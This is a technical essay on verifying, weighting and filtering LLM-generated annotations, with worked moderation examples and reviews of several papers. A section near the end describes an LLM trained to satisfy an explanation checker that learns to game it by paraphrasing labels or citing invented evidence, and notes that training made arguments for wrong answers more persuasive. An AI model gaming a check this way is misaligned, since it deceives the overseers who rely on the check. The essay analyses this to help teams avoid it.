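Chen, Yin and Tsang (2026), in *Verification and Co-Alignment via Heterogeneous Consistency for Preference-Aligned LLM Annotations*, use a small encoder both to find doubtful labels and to replace them. Their method, Heterogeneous-Consistency Co-Alignment (HCC), works like this:

1. People label a number of texts equal to 5% of the dataset.
2. MiniLM, an encoder with about 23 million parameters, gives every other text the label whose examples it most resembles.
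3. An LLM labels each text twice, once on its own and once with the encoder's label in the prompt.
4. If all three labels agree, the text counts as consistent. Otherwise it counts as inconsistent.
5. Each inconsistent text gets the most common label among the most similar consistent or human-labelled texts. A second round repeats this for texts whose new label differs from the old one.

The encoder reads only the text, not the explanation, so its disagreement with the LLM doesn't show whether the explanation supports the label. HCC uses the similar texts to choose the new label instead of prompting the LLM again.

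To judge whether a dataset needs correction, HCC divides the number of texts on which the two models agree by the number on which they disagree. If they agree on 8,000 of 10,000 texts, the ratio is 4. Across datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.93 with the accuracy of four LLMs. It can therefore help to identify difficult datasets without human labels, but a rise in the ratio after correction doesn't prove that the labels have improved. For GPT-4o mini, it rose on all eight datasets, while accuracy rose on five and fell on three. Four of the eight show the pattern:

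| Dataset | Encoder's accuracy | Agreement ratio, before and after | GPT-4o mini's accuracy, before and after HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | 79.0% | 2.06 → 5.20 | 81.4% → 87.9% |
| Reddit | 51.7% | 0.51 → 1.90 | 57.4% → 60.9% |
| Massive Intent | 61.8% | 1.47 → 3.30 | 76.9% → 72.5% |
| MTOP Intent | 52.5% | 0.74 → 1.66 | 75.0% → 67.1% |

The paper suggests that HCC works best with commercial LLMs when the initial ratio is above 1, but the results on Massive Intent and Reddit contradict this. The encoder's accuracy relative to the LLM's seems to be a better guide. On the three datasets where HCC made results worse, GPT-4o mini was 15 to 23 percentage points more accurate than the encoder before HCC. On the other five, it was at most 6 points ahead. Most of HCC's largest gain, from 32.5% to 82.4% for Llama-3-8B on CLINC, also came from the encoder, which reached 79.0% alone.

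The agreement ratio can rise without any gain in accuracy because the encoder influences both sides of the comparison. It provides one of the two labels, and it determines which texts count as similar when HCC replaces a label. An explanation-only checker would cause the same problem if a team automatically replaced each flagged label with the one the checker ranked highest. Every item would then pass, including the 720 whose original labels were right.

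Chen and colleagues stop after two rounds because the remaining disagreements are mostly hard cases, and further rounds could make the labels worse. Even the second round doesn't reliably improve accuracy. With GPT-3.5, it raised accuracy on Reddit by 16 to 17 points, depending on the encoder. On a dataset of banking questions, it lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 72.6% with one encoder but raised it slightly with the other three.

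## Giving doubtful labels less weight in training

If a team plans to train another classifier on the data but can't review every flagged label, it can keep the doubtful labels in the training set and give them less weight. This limits the damage from any that are wrong.

### How an LLM's errors reach a cheaper classifier

Training a small classifier on LLM labels saves money when there are millions of texts to sort. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, estimated that labeling 6.2 million tweets with GPT-4 would have cost $8,990 at the prices of the time. Having GPT-4 label only 1,000 tweets and training a classifier on them would have cost less than $15.

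They tried this on 14 social-science tasks, such as recognising hate speech or mentions of immigration. BERT trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels had a median F1 of 0.59, the same as GPT-4 and only slightly below the 0.62 for BERT trained on 1,000 human labels. Like GPT-4, though, the BERT trained on GPT-4's labels applied labels too readily. GPT-4 had a median recall of 0.80 and a median precision of 0.51, so it found most of the relevant texts but was wrong about nearly half of those it marked. BERT's recall and precision were 0.74 and 0.50 with GPT-4's labels, and 0.54 and 0.71 with human ones.

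Habitual errors like this do more harm than random ones. If an LLM mislabels one threat in ten at random, the classifier still sees nine right labels for every wrong one and learns to recognise threats. If the LLM labels most veiled threats as insults, the classifier learns to do the same, and more data only reinforces the mistake. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* expresses this as a sum of two terms:

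expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_LLM) + average of KL(P_LLM ‖ P̂)

P stands for the true label probabilities for a text, P_LLM for the LLM's and P̂ for the trained classifier's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. More LLM labels shrink only the second term. In the paper's experiments, RoBERTa sorted products into categories with 96% accuracy after training on human labels, 93% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 66% with labels from a 3-billion-parameter one. Weighting is meant to shrink the first term by changing which labels the classifier mostly learns from.

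### Weighting and dropping

Ordinary training treats every label as equally important. Weighted training multiplies each item's loss by a weight wᵢ:

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ · log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is the post, ŷᵢ is the LLM's label, and p is the probability from the new classifier, which takes the post, but not the explanation, as input. Dropping an item means giving it a weight of zero.

A label's training weight can be computed from the checker's likelihood gap G, for example as w = 1 / (1 + 2^(−G)). This equals the checker's probability for the LLM's label divided by the sum of that probability and the probability for the best alternative. For the label "insult" on the shop post, explanation A ("The writer warns of harm if the reader returns") gives a weight of 0.07, and the vague explanation B gives 0.49. Explanation C gives 0.98 even though it only repeats the label, so the team should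 mask label names in the explanations before computing weights.

Suppose 10% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and wrong labels get an average weight of 0.5 while right ones get 0.9. The wrong labels then have a total weight of 500 and the right ones 8,100, so the wrong labels' share of the total weight falls from 10% to 500 / 8,600, or 5.8%. Only the ratio of the two averages affects this share, so weights of 0.25 and 0.45 would give the same result.

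The checker that flags 600 of the 1,000 wrong labels and 720 of the 9,000 right ones allows a direct comparison between weighting and dropping:

| Treatment of the 1,320 flagged labels | Total weight of right labels | Total weight of wrong labels | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them at full weight | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Halve their weight | 8,640 | 700 | 7.5% |
| Drop them | 8,280 | 400 | 4.6% |

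Dropping the doubtful labels removes more of the errors than halving their weights, but it also discards 720 correct labels, many of them probably for posts that are hard to classify. Halving the weights is a compromise for a team that doesn't fully trust its checker.

Reducing the share of training weight on wrong labels doesn't guarantee a better classifier. Suppose all 1,000 wrong labels are veiled threats that the LLM called insults, and it labelled another 500 veiled threats correctly. If the wrong labels have an average weight of 0.5 and the correct ones 0.9, "insult" has a total weight of 500 among these posts and "threat" has 450, so the classifier will still tend to call veiled threats insults. If the wrong labels averaged 0.4 instead, "insult" would total only 400, and the classifier would tend to label veiled threats correctly. A slightly better checker could therefore take the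 classifier from avoiding almost none of these errors to avoiding nearly all of them. A checker trained on the LLM's own labels is likely to do worse on these posts because it will have learned to accept the LLM's habitual mistakes.

### How weighting can remove a class

Weighting can also make a whole class count for less in training. Suppose only 300 of the 10,000 labels are "threat", and the checker gives them an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.9 for the rest, because it was trained on few explanations of threats. The share of threats in the total weight falls from 3% to 1.5%. The classifier will be trained as if threats were half as common as they are, and it will miss more of them, even if all 300 labels were right.

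Doubling the weights of all posts labeled "threat" restores their share and preserves their relative weights. This is a mistake if the weights were low because many of those labels were wrong, so the team should have people label a sample of the posts before deciding.

Borderline posts can also get reduced weight, even though they help a classifier learn where one label ends and another begins. For example, "You're pathetic, and you'll be sorry if you come back" may get a weight of only about a half. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) avoids losing such posts by training two classifiers with different weights. It tracks how confident each classifier is in a text's label during training and how much that confidence varies. Ambiguous texts, with moderate confidence that varies a lot, get a high weight in one classifier and a low weight in the other. Texts that look mislabelled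 get a low weight in both.

### Trust scores for patents

Yoo and colleagues' Self-Filtered Distillation method comes closest to weighting labels by their explanations. Qwen3-30B assigned patents to one or more of 637 technical classes and explained its choice in fewer than 60 words. Each patent's trust score T was the unweighted average of three other scores. During training, the program dropped patents whose T was below a threshold and multiplied the loss of each remaining patent by its T.

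The table shows the three scores and how well a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, classified patents after training with a threshold of 0.9. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes, so common classes affect it most. With all three scores, micro-F1 was 0.960.

| Score | What it measures | Micro-F1 with this score alone | Micro-F1 with only the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Similarity between three explanations of the same patent | 0.932 | 0.957 |
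| Class entailment alignment | Similarity between the explanation and the definition of the predicted class | 0.952 | 0.797 |
| LLM agreement | A second LLM's rating of how well the explanation supports the labels | 0.893 | 0.922 |

The match with the class definition performed best alone, and removing it hurt performance most. This is encouraging for explanation-only scoring, because the match score doesn't use the patent's text. The second LLM was probably given that text. The paper's formula includes only the explanation and the labels, but the published prompt also includes the original text, which would let the LLM catch false explanations as well as unsupported labels.

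However, the ablation doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of each score. Self-consistency and LLM agreement each did better alone than together. Combined, they gave a micro-F1 of 0.797, below the 0.821 from training without any trust scores. With the threshold fixed at 0.9, each combination of scores keeps a different number of patents, so the results reflect the amount of training data as well as its quality. Two of the single-score results are also identical, to three decimals, to those of two baselines that the paper describes as different methods.

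Changing the threshold shows where the gain came from:

| Threshold for T | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 0.821 | 0.401 |
| 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.439 |
| 0.8 | 0.890 | 0.462 |
| 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.404 |

At a threshold of 0.5, almost every patent stayed in the training data, and the results were the same as without trust scores. If that run also weighted the losses, as the formula implies, weighting did not help and the whole gain came from dropping patents. The strictest threshold also hurt rare classes: macro-F1, which counts every class equally, peaked at 0.8 and then lost almost all of its gain.

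The rise in micro-F1 from 0.821 to 0.960 is surprisingly large for a change in the training data alone. It is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many patents passed each threshold. To reach an average of 0.9, an explanation needs a similarity of at least 0.7 to the class definition even if its other two scores are perfect. The filter may therefore favour explanations that mostly repeat the definition, which is a form of label leakage.

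The headline improvement of 38.7% in macro-F1 needs even more caution because it comes from comparing a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the method (0.556) with a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained without it (0.401). With the smaller model in both cases, macro-F1 rose only from 0.401 to 0.404. Over 1,000 patents, the trust scores correlated fairly well (0.685) with ratings from people who had experience examining patents. But those people rated the quality of the explanations, so the correlation doesn't show that low scores identify wrong labels.

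### Weighting by the new model's own losses

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, needed no separate checker. They trained a small language model, the student, to reproduce ChatGPT's explanations of reasoning problems and then the answers. For each item they measured the student's loss on the explanation, ℓₑ, and on the answer, ℓₐ. They took a high answer loss as a sign that the explanation failed to support the answer. The weight of item i is

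wᵢ = softmaxᵢ( −(ℓₑ + ℓₐ + |ℓₑ − ℓₐ|) / τ )

where the softmax runs over the items in a training batch, and the temperature τ controls how much the weights differ. With τ = 5, the value in most of the experiments, an item whose losses are both 3 gets about 37% of the weight of one whose losses are both 0.5.

The sum ℓₑ + ℓₐ + |ℓₑ − ℓₐ| always equals twice the larger loss, so the answer loss has no effect on the weight whenever the explanation is harder to predict than the answer. This undermines the difference term, which is meant to capture how well the explanation and answer fit together. For example, an unusual explanation that leads clearly to its answer, with losses of 3 and 0.1, gets the same weight as an equally unusual one that does not, with losses of 3 and 3.

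Weighting alone raised the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B on difficult reasoning problems from 58.5% to 60.9%. Using only the sum of the two losses gave 60.2%, and using only their difference gave 59.8%. The test set contained about 1,300 problems, so the full gain is about 31 more correct answers and could partly be due to chance. Weighting seemed to help more when the student was also taught to correct faulty explanations, raising accuracy from 63.1% to 69.8%. The combined result depended on the temperature, falling to 64.8% at τ = 1, where a few easy items dominate each batch, and to 66.1% at τ = 10, where the weights are almost equal.

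These results may not carry over to moderation. The answers in the training data were correct, so the method was compensating for bad explanations, not wrong labels. The student also saw each question, so its answer loss could be low even if it didn't use the explanation. Explanations may also matter more for reasoning problems. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* compared training with and without explanations on 18 tasks, and found that they raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on mathematics but lowered it on 11 of the tasks.

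A checker that sees only the explanation gives a cleaner version of the answer loss, −log q(ŷ | e), because it can't guess the label from the post. The team should compute this loss by cross-fitting, so that no checker scores an explanation it was trained on. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) takes the same precaution with ordinary classifiers, then drops the texts with the highest losses.

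### Why filtering often changes so little

Before LLM labels became common, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* that existing techniques for handling wrong labels did not always improve BERT's text classification and sometimes made it worse.

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* tested a filter that used the entropy of the LLM's label probabilities to find the most uncertain 5% or 25% of labels and replaced them with human ones. This should help more than dropping those labels or giving them less weight. The researchers trained RoBERTa five times on each dataset and measured the share of test texts that got the same label every time. On tweets containing toxic language, this share fell from 77.49% to 56.20%.

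That figure understates how well the filter worked. The share of stable predictions rose on the other three datasets, including from 30% to 53% on party manifestos. On the toxic tweets, macro-F1 rose from 56.5 to 61.4, and chance-corrected agreement between the runs hardly changed. The unfiltered classifiers may have given nearly every tweet the most common label, which would make their predictions stable but wrong for tweets with rarer labels.

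More worryingly, accuracy fell slightly on three of the four datasets, even though the filter had added human labels, so the labels with the highest entropy were probably not the ones that hurt accuracy most. A different filter replaced labels that changed when the prompt contained different examples. It raised accuracy on the manifestos from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% that RoBERTa reached with only human labels. The paper doesn't report how many labels this filter replaced, so the filter may have done better partly because it used more human labels.

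Pangakis and Wolken also tested consistency, but they dropped the inconsistent labels. GPT-4 labelled each of 1,250 texts three times, and they removed about 250 texts on which its answers varied. The consistent labels were considerably more accurate, yet BERT's F1 fell by an average of 0.004 across the 14 tasks. Losing a fifth of the training data may have roughly cancelled out the benefit of cleaner labels. BERT's F1 fell most on the three tasks where GPT-4's own F1 was lowest: hate speech (from 0.276 to 0.210), fear speech and neutral remarks about immigration. GPT-4 may have repeated the same errors on these tasks, in which case the filter would have kept those errors and removed useful examples.

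Research on a related task suggests that the main difficulty is identifying which labels are wrong. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) studied models that find names of people, places and other things in a text by labeling each word, with most words labeled "not a name". When the researchers used the correct labels to identify every wrong one and left the wrong ones out of training, the model did almost as well as one trained only on correct labels.

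In practice the correct labels are unknown, so Merdjanovska and colleagues found words on which the model disagreed with the LLM and used the model's confidence to decide which to leave out. Using one confidence threshold for all words often lowered F1, for example from 69.6 to 64.4 on medical texts. A rule that targeted one type of error worked better. On the same texts, a rule applied only to words that the LLM had not marked as names raised F1 to 70.7. In 9 of 12 sets of LLM labels, the best rule was the one that targeted the most common type of error.

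Choosing the best rule for each dataset gave gains of 0.8 to 2.0 points, but a team would have to choose before seeing the test results. The paper's recommended default rule gained about 0.65 points on average across the four datasets and lost 0.2 on one. For moderation, the equivalent would be to reduce the weight of only the doubtful "insult" labels, if a hand-labelled sample showed that most errors were threats labelled as insults.

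A team that trains its model to write explanations as well as labels can also replace a bad explanation and keep the post. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, had LLMs write ten explanations for each social media post about depression. GPT-4o compared them with the post and the diagnostic criteria, and the researchers trained smaller models on the best one. F1 rose in 25 of 27 combinations of LLM, smaller model and prompt, and fell by less than one point in the other two. Posts were dropped only if the LLM refused to explain them, so choosing the best explanation can't remove examples of a rare class. It also can't correct a wrong label or help an encoder that learns only from posts and labels.

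Before relying on weights, a team can test them by training three classifiers: one with equal weights, one with the checker's weights and one with the checker's weights shuffled at random among the posts with each label. Shuffling keeps each class's share of the total weight, but a post's weight no longer depends on how well its explanation supports its label. If the classifier with shuffled weights does as well as the one with the checker's weights, the support scores aren't helping. The team should repeat each training run several times and test the classifiers on posts that people have labelled. It should compare the results separately for each label, because a classifier could stop finding threats and still have a good overall average.

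## When agreement between the two models is weak evidence

Flags, re-runs and training weights all assume that a label is more likely to be right if the checker agrees with it. If two moderators label a post separately and both choose "threat", their agreement is good evidence because separate mistakes seldom coincide. Agreement between two models is equally good evidence only if:

1. their errors are sufficiently independent, so the second model is usually right when the first is wrong;
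2. the second model has its own access to the evidence; and
3. nobody has shaped what it reads to win its agreement.

In explanation-only scoring, the LLM under test writes everything the checker reads, so a team can't take any of these conditions for granted.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose an LLM and a second model both read 10,000 posts and decide whether each one is a threat. The LLM is wrong about 10% of them and the second model about 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are wrong together:

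P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. If there are only two possible labels, the models always agree when both are wrong.

| Errors | Posts on which both are wrong | Posts on which they agree | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 50 | 8,600 | 0.6% |
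| Correlated (ρ = 0.39) | 305 | 9,110 | 3.3% |
| Shared as far as possible (ρ = 0.69) | 500 | 9,500 | 5.3% |

The second model is 95% accurate in every row. On items where the two models agree, the LLM's error rate falls from 10% to 0.6% if their errors are independent, but only to 5.3% if all the second model's errors are on items the LLM also gets wrong.

The middle row uses a correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine LLMs from seven model families on natural language inference (NLI). At that correlation, nine models provide as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and two provide as much as 1.4. All nine gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and about 29 of those labels were wrong. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people and the sample deliberately included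 many pairs on which people disagreed.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example closer to moderation, in which two LLMs sorted documents into categories such as assassination and riot. The Llama model mislabelled 9 of 50 assassination documents as "other". The Gemma model made the same mistake on 14 of the 50, including 8 of Llama's 9. If the errors were independent, we would expect an overlap of only two or three documents.

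Choosing a second model from another family does not reliably prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. A second way of reading the activations reversed that small difference.

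Agreement can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a consensus of independently trained models can pick correct answers better than models trained to score reasoning. According to its analysis, this depends on the models' errors being uncorrelated.

Explanation-only scoring makes that condition harder to meet. A second model with independent errors and a 5% error rate would agree with 5% of the LLM's wrong labels. A checker that flags 60% of the wrong labels, as in the moderation example, agrees with the other 40%. This can happen even if the checker shares none of the LLM's errors about threats, because a good argument for the wrong label is enough to produce agreement.

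### No evidence of its own

The checker doesn't receive the post, so it can detect when an explanation supports a different label, but it can't supply information the LLM left out or correct details the LLM got wrong.

Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, measured how much this kind of dependence can weaken a check. They asked Mistral-7B questions about company filings and gave it passages in which they had changed one figure. A check that compared the model's answers with the altered passages flagged 35% of them, while a check against the original passages flagged 77%. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-8B, the figures were 68% and 90%. The experiments used only 60 and 40 questions, and the second check's results are an upper limit because it was given the correct passages. Asking Mistral the same question five times did not reveal the errors either, because its answers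 agreed with one another about as often as before the change, even though none of the majority answers was correct.

An explanation-only checker is at a disadvantage compared with the check that caught 35%, because it reads the LLM's account of the evidence but not the evidence itself. Training on moderators' labels gives it some outside information about which kinds of explanation are often wrong, but not about whether a particular explanation is wrong.

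### How the checker learns the LLM's mistakes

A checker trained on the LLM's own labels lacks even this outside information. It can still catch occasional errors, but it learns to repeat the errors the LLM makes consistently.

Suppose the explanations for 1,000 posts say that the writer "hints at consequences", and all 1,000 posts are threats. If the LLM labels 30 of them insults by chance, the checker learns to give "insult" a probability of about 0.03 after such an explanation. The likelihood gap for those 30 labels is −5.0 bits, so the checker flags them all. But if the LLM consistently mislabels veiled threats and labels 900 of the posts insults, the checker learns a probability of 0.90. It then passes the 900 wrong labels with a gap of +3.2 bits and flags the 100 correct ones, so for these posts disagreement between the models is a sign that the label is correct.

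Cross-fitting doesn't prevent this, because the LLM has the same tendency in every part of the data. A calibration test against the LLM's labels wouldn't reveal it either, because the checker's 0.90 would match the observed frequency exactly.

Merdjanovska and colleagues observed this kind of inheritance in models that find names in text. They compared the errors of an encoder trained on LLM labels with the LLM's own errors on the same test texts. The LLM had also made an error in 79% of the places where the encoder missed a name, and in 55% of the places where the encoder found a name but gave it the wrong type. Giving a name the wrong type is more like confusing a threat with an insult. Their encoder could sometimes have learned better from the original texts, whereas a checker reads only explanations, which may already contain a case for the LLM's mistake.

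### What agreement is worth on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each participant put the same question to a model 50 times. Ding recorded three measures for each question:

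- **C, self-consistency:** the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one.
- **A, sample accuracy:** the share of the 50 answers that were right.
- **M, majority correctness:** 1 if the most common answer was right, and 0 otherwise.

In every comparison, self-consistency predicted whether the majority answer was correct, but only weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. It worked worst for the largest model. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall, but it was that consistent in only 62% of cases, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong.

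To study agreement between different models, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. When both models were wrong, the question was how often they had chosen the same wrong option:

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

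GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on roughly 22 to 29 of the 46 questions. At least a third of the answers it shared with Haiku or Sonnet were therefore wrong, compared with about half of all its answers. Agreement raised the chance that an answer was right, but by much less than it would have if the models' errors had been independent. The numbers are small, the result for Opus could be due to chance, and Ding notes that a few questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer recorded.

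These percentages don't apply directly to an encoder that reads explanations. All of Ding's models saw the questions, and the science questions were so hard that the models got about half wrong. Moderation labels are more often right, so fewer of the labels that both models agree on would be wrong. An encoder also gives the same output every time it reads the same explanation, so a team can't learn anything from its self-consistency.

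GPT-4.1's consistency was a poor guide to correctness partly because it was high for most questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. A checker that gives almost every explanation a high score has the same weakness, however accurate the LLM is.

A high pass rate is also a poor reason to prefer one LLM to another. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models generate outputs to meet a condition, then judge whether those outputs met it. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more mistakes from a physician-confirmed set, even after controlling for scores on medical exam questions. But ten models is a small sample, and the pattern held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept.

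### Training the LLM to satisfy the checker

A team might train its LLM to raise the support score. In reinforcement learning, the LLM would write several explanations for each post, the checker would score them, and training would make the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward is log q(ŷ | e), it does not depend on the post, so an explanation that cites an invented insult can get the same reward as one that cites a real insult. The LLM can also raise its score by paraphrasing the label or using phrases the checker associates with it. Preference training on PEX scores showed signs of this, producing explanations that opened by stating the answer.

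Suppose the checker originally flags 600 of 1,000 wrong labels and 720 of 9,000 right ones. The team then trains the LLM to pass the check, after which the checker flags only 50 of each, although the labels haven't changed. The pass rate has risen from 87% to 99%, but the share of wrong labels among those that pass has also risen, from 4.6% to 9.6%. The check is now almost useless, since 10% of all the labels are wrong.

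Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, used a more careful reward. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about mathematics, medicine and elementary science. An LLM judge scored how well each explanation supported the chosen answer. Unlike an explanation-only checker, this judge also read the question, the options and sometimes background facts, but not the correct answer. The reward was

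R = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 · max(C − Q, 0)

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the model's probability for its answer, and Q is the judge's score from 0 to 1. T combines the last two, and is highest when both are high and close together:

T = 0.6Q + 0.4C − 0.6 · max(C − Q, 0) − 0.4 · max(Q − C, 0), limited to the range 0 to 1

Correctness matters most in this reward. For an answer with C = 0.95, raising Q from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the reward from 0.97 to 1.17 if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the reward still rises, from −0.26 to −0.20. The training therefore slightly favours convincing arguments over weak ones even when the answer is wrong, which is the opposite of what an error check needs.

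Xiong and colleagues compared CoRA with training that rewarded only correct answers. Three judges scored the explanations, and one of them, GPT-OSS, had also provided the scores for training. The largest change was for Gemma 2 on medical questions:

| Training | Accuracy | Support, Llama judge | Support, Qwen judge | Support, GPT-OSS judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 81.5 | 72.1 | 69.8 |
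| Correct answers only | 54.6% | 82.6 | 74.6 | 72.0 |
| CoRA | 55.6% | 94.5 | 84.1 | 78.7 |

The scores rose most with the two judges that had no part in the training, so Gemma hadn't merely learned the quirks of one judge. But 44.4% of Gemma's answers were still wrong after training. The Llama judge's scores averaged 94.5, so even if it gave 100 to every explanation of a right answer, its scores for explanations of wrong answers must have averaged at least 87. Before training, that minimum was 61.

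Across all nine combinations of model and subject, the Llama judge's support scores averaged 3.5 points higher with CoRA than with training on correct answers only. Accuracy was just 0.2 points higher, so most of the improvement was in the explanations rather than the answers.

Some of the explanations may still contain better reasons. In one published example, the untrained model chose the right answer but its explanation included the false claim that bats lay eggs, which the CoRA version left out. On mathematics questions, simple features of the text, such as its length and number of hedges, predicted Qwen2.5's correctness better after CoRA than after training on correct answers only (AUROC of 0.74 versus 0.59). The other two models gained much less over that baseline, and the features were weak predictors on the other subjects. Nobody compared the judges' scores with human ratings, and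 LLM judges can share a bias toward the same kind of writing. The results are stronger evidence that the text became more persuasive than that the reasons improved.

An explanation-only checker would make a worse training target than CoRA's judge, because it can't penalise a false statement about the post. It is safest to keep its score out of training. A team that does train on the score should evaluate the resulting model with hand-labelled posts and a checker that wasn't used in the training.

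### Checking the explanation against the post

The main remedy is to add a second check that reads the post and tests whether the explanation is true of it. The support check should still run without the post.

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, describe a small model that could do this. It has 1 billion parameters, reads a document and a claim, writes a short piece of reasoning, then decides whether the document supports the claim. For moderation, the procedure would be:

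1. Remove any clause that states the label, and split the rest of the explanation into separate claims about the post.
2. Give the verifier the post as the document, along with one claim at a time.
3. Send the item for review if the verifier rejects any claim.

Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck on 24,100 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini, keeping only those where GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the existing label. ThinknCheck's balanced accuracy on a collection of nine datasets was 78.1%, slightly above the 77.4% of MiniCheck, a verifier seven times its size. It scored 64.7% on scientific claims and only 52.2% on claims that require arithmetic, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

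A version trained without the reasoning scored 57.5% on the main collection, while AlignScore, an older verifier with 355 million parameters that writes no reasoning, scored 70.4%. Rao and colleagues take the 57.5% as proof that the reasoning is essential, but that version may have trained badly.

ThinknCheck tends to accept claims that repeat the document's words, and it has trouble with negation and timing. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts in the right format, it more often accepted claims just because they reused the document's phrases, and its balanced accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2%. On scientific claims, its most common error was excessive caution. A moderation team could see both word-matching and excessive caution, because fair explanations often paraphrase the post.

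At this accuracy, false alarms would be common. Suppose 5% of 10,000 explanations are untrue, and the verifier correctly judges 78% of the true ones and 78% of the untrue ones. It would reject 390 of the 500 untrue explanations but also 2,090 of the 9,500 true ones, so only 16% of its rejections would be correct. Raising the threshold for rejection might help, but Rao and colleagues leave calibration of the verifier's scores to future work, so the team would have to tune the threshold on its own posts. Fine-tuning on moderation examples would probably help more, since the verifier's training documents were quite different.

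Even an accurate verifier would leave some wrong labels undetected. The table shows what the two checks should do if both work as intended:

| Post and wrong label | Explanation | Support check | Grounding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop post, "insult" | "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns." | Flags it | Passes it |
| Shop post, "insult" | "The writer calls the reader a worthless thief." | Passes it | Flags it |
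| Ice-cream post, "threat" | "The writer tells the reader that they will be dead when the writer gets home." | Passes it | Passes it |

The last item passes both checks because neither tests for omissions, such as the question about ice cream. The checks also can't show whether an explanation is faithful, and they can't be used when the LLM gives a label without an explanation.

Catching an omission requires labeling the post without reading the LLM's explanation. A moderator can do this for a random sample of the posts that passed both checks. A classifier trained on human labels can do it for every post, although it may miss the same jokes as the LLM.
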